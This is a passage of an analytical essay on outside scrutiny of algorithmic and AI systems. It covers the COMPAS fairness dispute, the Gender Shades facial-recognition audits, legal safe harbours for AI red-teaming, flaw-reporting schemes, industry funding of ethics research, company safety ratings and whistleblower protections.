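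Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness when one group has a higher arrest rate than the other. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will have a new arrest. If the score misses a share m of these, it correctly flags Np(1 − m) people. Suppose that a share v of everyone it flags goes on to a new arrest, which is Northpointe's measure. The number it flags wrongly must then be Np(1 − m) × (1 − v)/v. Dividing this by the N(1 − p) people with no new arrest gives the false alarm rate, which is ProPublica's measure:

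f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of the people a score flags as high risk are arrested again, and the score misses 40 per cent of those who are arrested again. If half of one group is arrested again, the false alarm rate, meaning the share of people not arrested again whom the score flags, is 40 per cent. If 30 per cent of the other group is arrested again, its false alarm rate is only 17 per cent. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. Because those rates differed, only a perfect score could have made all three measures equal across the two groups.

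Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. A judge may care most about what a high score means, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of wrongly getting one. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, p is too high for them, and a score can meet Northpointe's definition while reproducing police bias.

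ProPublica published its data, so others could check its audit. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in the data. The journalists had excluded people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept many who had one. This raised the overall rate of new arrests from about 36 per cent to 45. The error hardly affected the false alarm rates, which are calculated only from people with no new arrest, so ProPublica's main finding held. The audit helped propel academic research on algorithmic fairness, but Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, went on selling the scores.

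### Naming the companies

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had a more measurable effect on the companies they audited. For *Gender Shades* (2018) they tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. Any developer could pay to use it. Existing collections of test photographs contained as few as 5 per cent darker-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set from pictures of members of parliament in African and European countries. All three products had their highest error rate for darker-skinned women.

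They sent their results to the companies in December 2017, without naming any of them in the paper, and published the names the following February. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. In August 2018, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the three companies' products and added those of Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered. The table gives the gap in error rate between the group each product handled worst and the group it handled best.

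| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

This suggests that companies fix problems that an auditor publicly blames them for, and perhaps that naming several rivals at once makes each of them act faster. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. Stronger evidence is that IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

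IBM also repeated the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99 per cent confidence. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17 per cent. A reader who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem nearly solved.

The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, Asian and African American faces produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. To diversify its data, IBM collected photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them. Critics who oppose any police use of facial recognition may see a more accurate product as a step backwards, but civil rights groups used the audit to argue for restrictions, and in June 2020 Amazon paused police use of its software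 for a year.

### What stops an uninvited auditor

Buolamwini and Gebru used the products as ordinary customers, but a company can choose its customers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviews the policies of seven AI companies. Many safety tests involve getting a model to produce something it should refuse, and the terms of service forbid this. If a researcher breaks the terms, the company can close her account without explanation or take her to court.

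The group knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that it reproduced copyrighted material. He lost his subscription fees each time, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from signing up again. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

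American law adds to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

Researchers told the group that they chose less sensitive topics, delayed their work or showed their findings only to friends. These accounts came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they leave out anyone the rules had scared off completely. Many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. That protected their work from account suspensions but drew attention away from products that the public used more.

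Even with a secure account, an outsider sees only the model's answers. If a chatbot refuses a request, she may be unable to tell whether the model declined it or a separate filter blocked it. The developer can also change the model before anyone repeats her test, and she can't start testing until the model is on sale.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise two "safe harbours". Under the legal one, a developer would not sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details private for 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. The developer would not be the sole judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the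 time.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher. This is a small problem for the legal promise, because a court can look afterwards at what the person did, and somebody who sold a method of attack would get no protection. It is a bigger problem for the promise about accounts. If a user keeps asking for help with a nerve agent, the developer has to decide quickly whether to cut him off, and finding out a month later that he had lied could be disastrous. The group suggests letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance. This would work for the most dangerous subjects if developers did not choose only friendly institutions.

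Companies cannot promise researchers that prosecutors will not charge them. In 2022 the US Justice Department said that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy may not cover tests of how a model behaves. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes in which businesses pay hackers to find flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

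Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, though the scope remained unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that join promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else sues. Joining is voluntary, and HackerOne profits when more companies invite hackers to test their products. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selected its own network of testers, some of whom worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic told researchers not to disclose a flaw without notice from the company, though it said it only wanted to coordinate the timing.

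In the same month, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours as a next step. They added that the protection should depend on following best practice and should not leave a "liability gap", in which an injured person has nobody to sue.

American lawmakers have done less than the companies. Researchers petitioned for an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to study bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over access to their systems. The EU has gone further for online platforms with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to give qualified researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to apply for internal data too. The Commission fined X in 2025, partly for obstructing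 such research. But the right covers only designated platforms and search engines, so it does not help someone who wants to test an AI model sold to employers.

### Telling everybody a flaw affects

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits still has to report a flaw to somebody who can fix it. A trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on its rivals, but companies seldom pass on the reports they receive. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal with 34 authors, in which researchers would fill in a standard report covering the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs. A central body would send the report to all the affected companies and, after a delay, tell the public.

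A year later, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases in *FLARE-AI*. The systems' forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, which matters to anyone worried about losing an account or a job. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that these systems existed.

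The group consulted 49 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a tool that turns one submission into a report for every organisation concerned. The tool has six compulsory questions. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, but called it a demonstration because it delivered reports to only a few organisations. The others still have to agree to receive them.

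A company can also ignore a private report. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this by giving the companies less than two months before publishing. Any central body would need to set similar deadlines, extended only for flaws that are dangerous to describe publicly.

### Universities and industry money

Many uninvited auditors work at universities, which take money from the companies they might audit. Parviainen gives several examples in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*. Oxford received at least £17 million from Google in the 2010s, mostly for technical research. Facebook donated $7.5 million in 2019 for an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich, and Amazon joined the US National Science Foundation in funding research on fairness. In 2023, a company that paid $75,000 to sponsor FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in computing, got its logo displayed at the venue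 and thanks from the stage.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. They looked up computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. These universities are among the strongest in the field and probably attract more of this money than most.

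Thao Phan and colleagues, whose work Parviainen discusses, describe a "virtue economy" in which university ethics labs are the suppliers and technology companies are the buyers. The companies gain a reputation for taking ethics seriously by associating with respected scholars. On this account, a company does not need to change anyone's findings, because a scholar who criticises it freely gives it more credibility than one who flatters it. Phan and colleagues accept that the scholars also gain resources to pursue their criticism.

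The argument is persuasive about why companies give the money, but it is hard to test because, under it, both praise and criticism from a funded scholar are useful to the company. It also doesn't show whether the funded research is any worse.

Medical researchers have found a way to measure whether funding affects findings. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared studies of drugs and devices by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. A similar comparison for AI would match funded and unfunded studies of the same products. *The Grey Hoodie Project* counts who received money, which shows that conflicts of interest are common but only suggests that they affect the findings.

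Money can distort a field even if every scholar in it is honest. Suppose 50 researchers want to make facial recognition more accurate and another 50 want to ask whether the police should have it. A company funds 25 of those working on accuracy, who can then publish two papers a year instead of one. The field now produces 75 papers a year on accuracy and 50 on whether to use the technology. Nobody has changed her mind or hidden a result, but a legislator who reads the literature will come away thinking accuracy is the main issue.

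Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, distinguish this steering of a field from ethics washing, which they define as deliberately using research to divert attention from a sponsor's problem. A researcher may be unable to tell which she is part of. For instance, a company could endow a chair because it expects a scandal, and the applicants would never know. In another example, based on a real case, a law professor refused to advise a surveillance project because she thought it conflicted with human rights, then learned that the applicants had listed her as its ethics adviser and won the grant. Herzog and colleagues want academics to agree on common limits, so that work one scholar refuses does not go to a less scrupulous colleague.

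*Gender Shades* shows how little a tie to a company proves by itself. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division when she helped to audit Microsoft's software. That software had the smallest gap of the three, which might look suspicious, but the paper still reported a gap of more than 20 points and described the method in enough detail for others to repeat the test. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021, after Google had parted with both Gebru and Mitchell. Losing a sponsor is a much greater threat to a lab that depends on one company than to a conference with several sponsors, so universities should disclose how much of a lab's budget comes from each company, not only whether it takes company money.

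### Rating the companies from outside

Some outside groups grade the developers themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven researchers and governance experts award the grades, using public information and whatever the companies provide. In July, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

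The letter grades exaggerate some differences and hide others. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The institute uses the American scale, where B− starts at 2.7 and C+ at 2.3. Anthropic was just short of a B−, and OpenAI was only 0.02 short of Anthropic's C+ although it scored 0.38 lower. eWeek notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs.

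A company's grade partly reflects how much it discloses, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the index did not suit companies that let people download their models. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, such as control over how customers use a model, but it does not explain why Mistral did not answer the survey. The survey may still be drawing out information that companies would not otherwise publish. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the previous edition.

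The index is most useful for comparing companies' promises over time. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone could have discovered this by comparing old and new policies, but few people read them. The reviewers also judged every company's plans for controlling human-level AI inadequate, failing six of the nine and giving none a grade above D+.

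The raters have interests too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so low grades suit its cause. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, which ranked first. Using an outside panel reduces both worries, though the institute still chooses the reviewers and the indicators.

Commercial firms also test the models directly. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions with prizes for getting AI systems to break their rules. These competitions measure a model's behavior without relying on its developer's disclosures, but a skilled attacker's success is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter the same failure.

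Gray Swan sells AI security products and testing. Alarming results can help sell its services, but it also has reason to stay on good terms with developers that might buy them. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nothing suggests that any of this has affected its results, but Gray Swan could address doubts by letting a university repeat a random sample of its tests.

### Staff who speak out

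Employees can reveal things that customers and raters can't see. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to US securities regulators and The Wall Street Journal. In some of them, Facebook's own researchers reported that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. An audit of the app done without Facebook's cooperation could not have shown that the company already knew this.

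Employees who speak out can lose a lot of money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said that it would not take back former employees' shares and released them from the promise not to criticise it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 may have made the remaining ones more cautious, whatever the real reason for it.

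Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. They help an engineer who finds that hiring software illegally discriminates, but do much less for one who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model, since the release may be legal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns and update the person who used it on their response.

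The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may not qualify. It applies to reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect a wider group of AI workers, including contractors.

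The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They protect a person who goes to the press if she first reported the problem to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if she has reason to believe the danger to the public is imminent. An employee in Paris who goes to a newspaper about an unsafe model could have a legal defence that a colleague in San Francisco would not get from SB 53.
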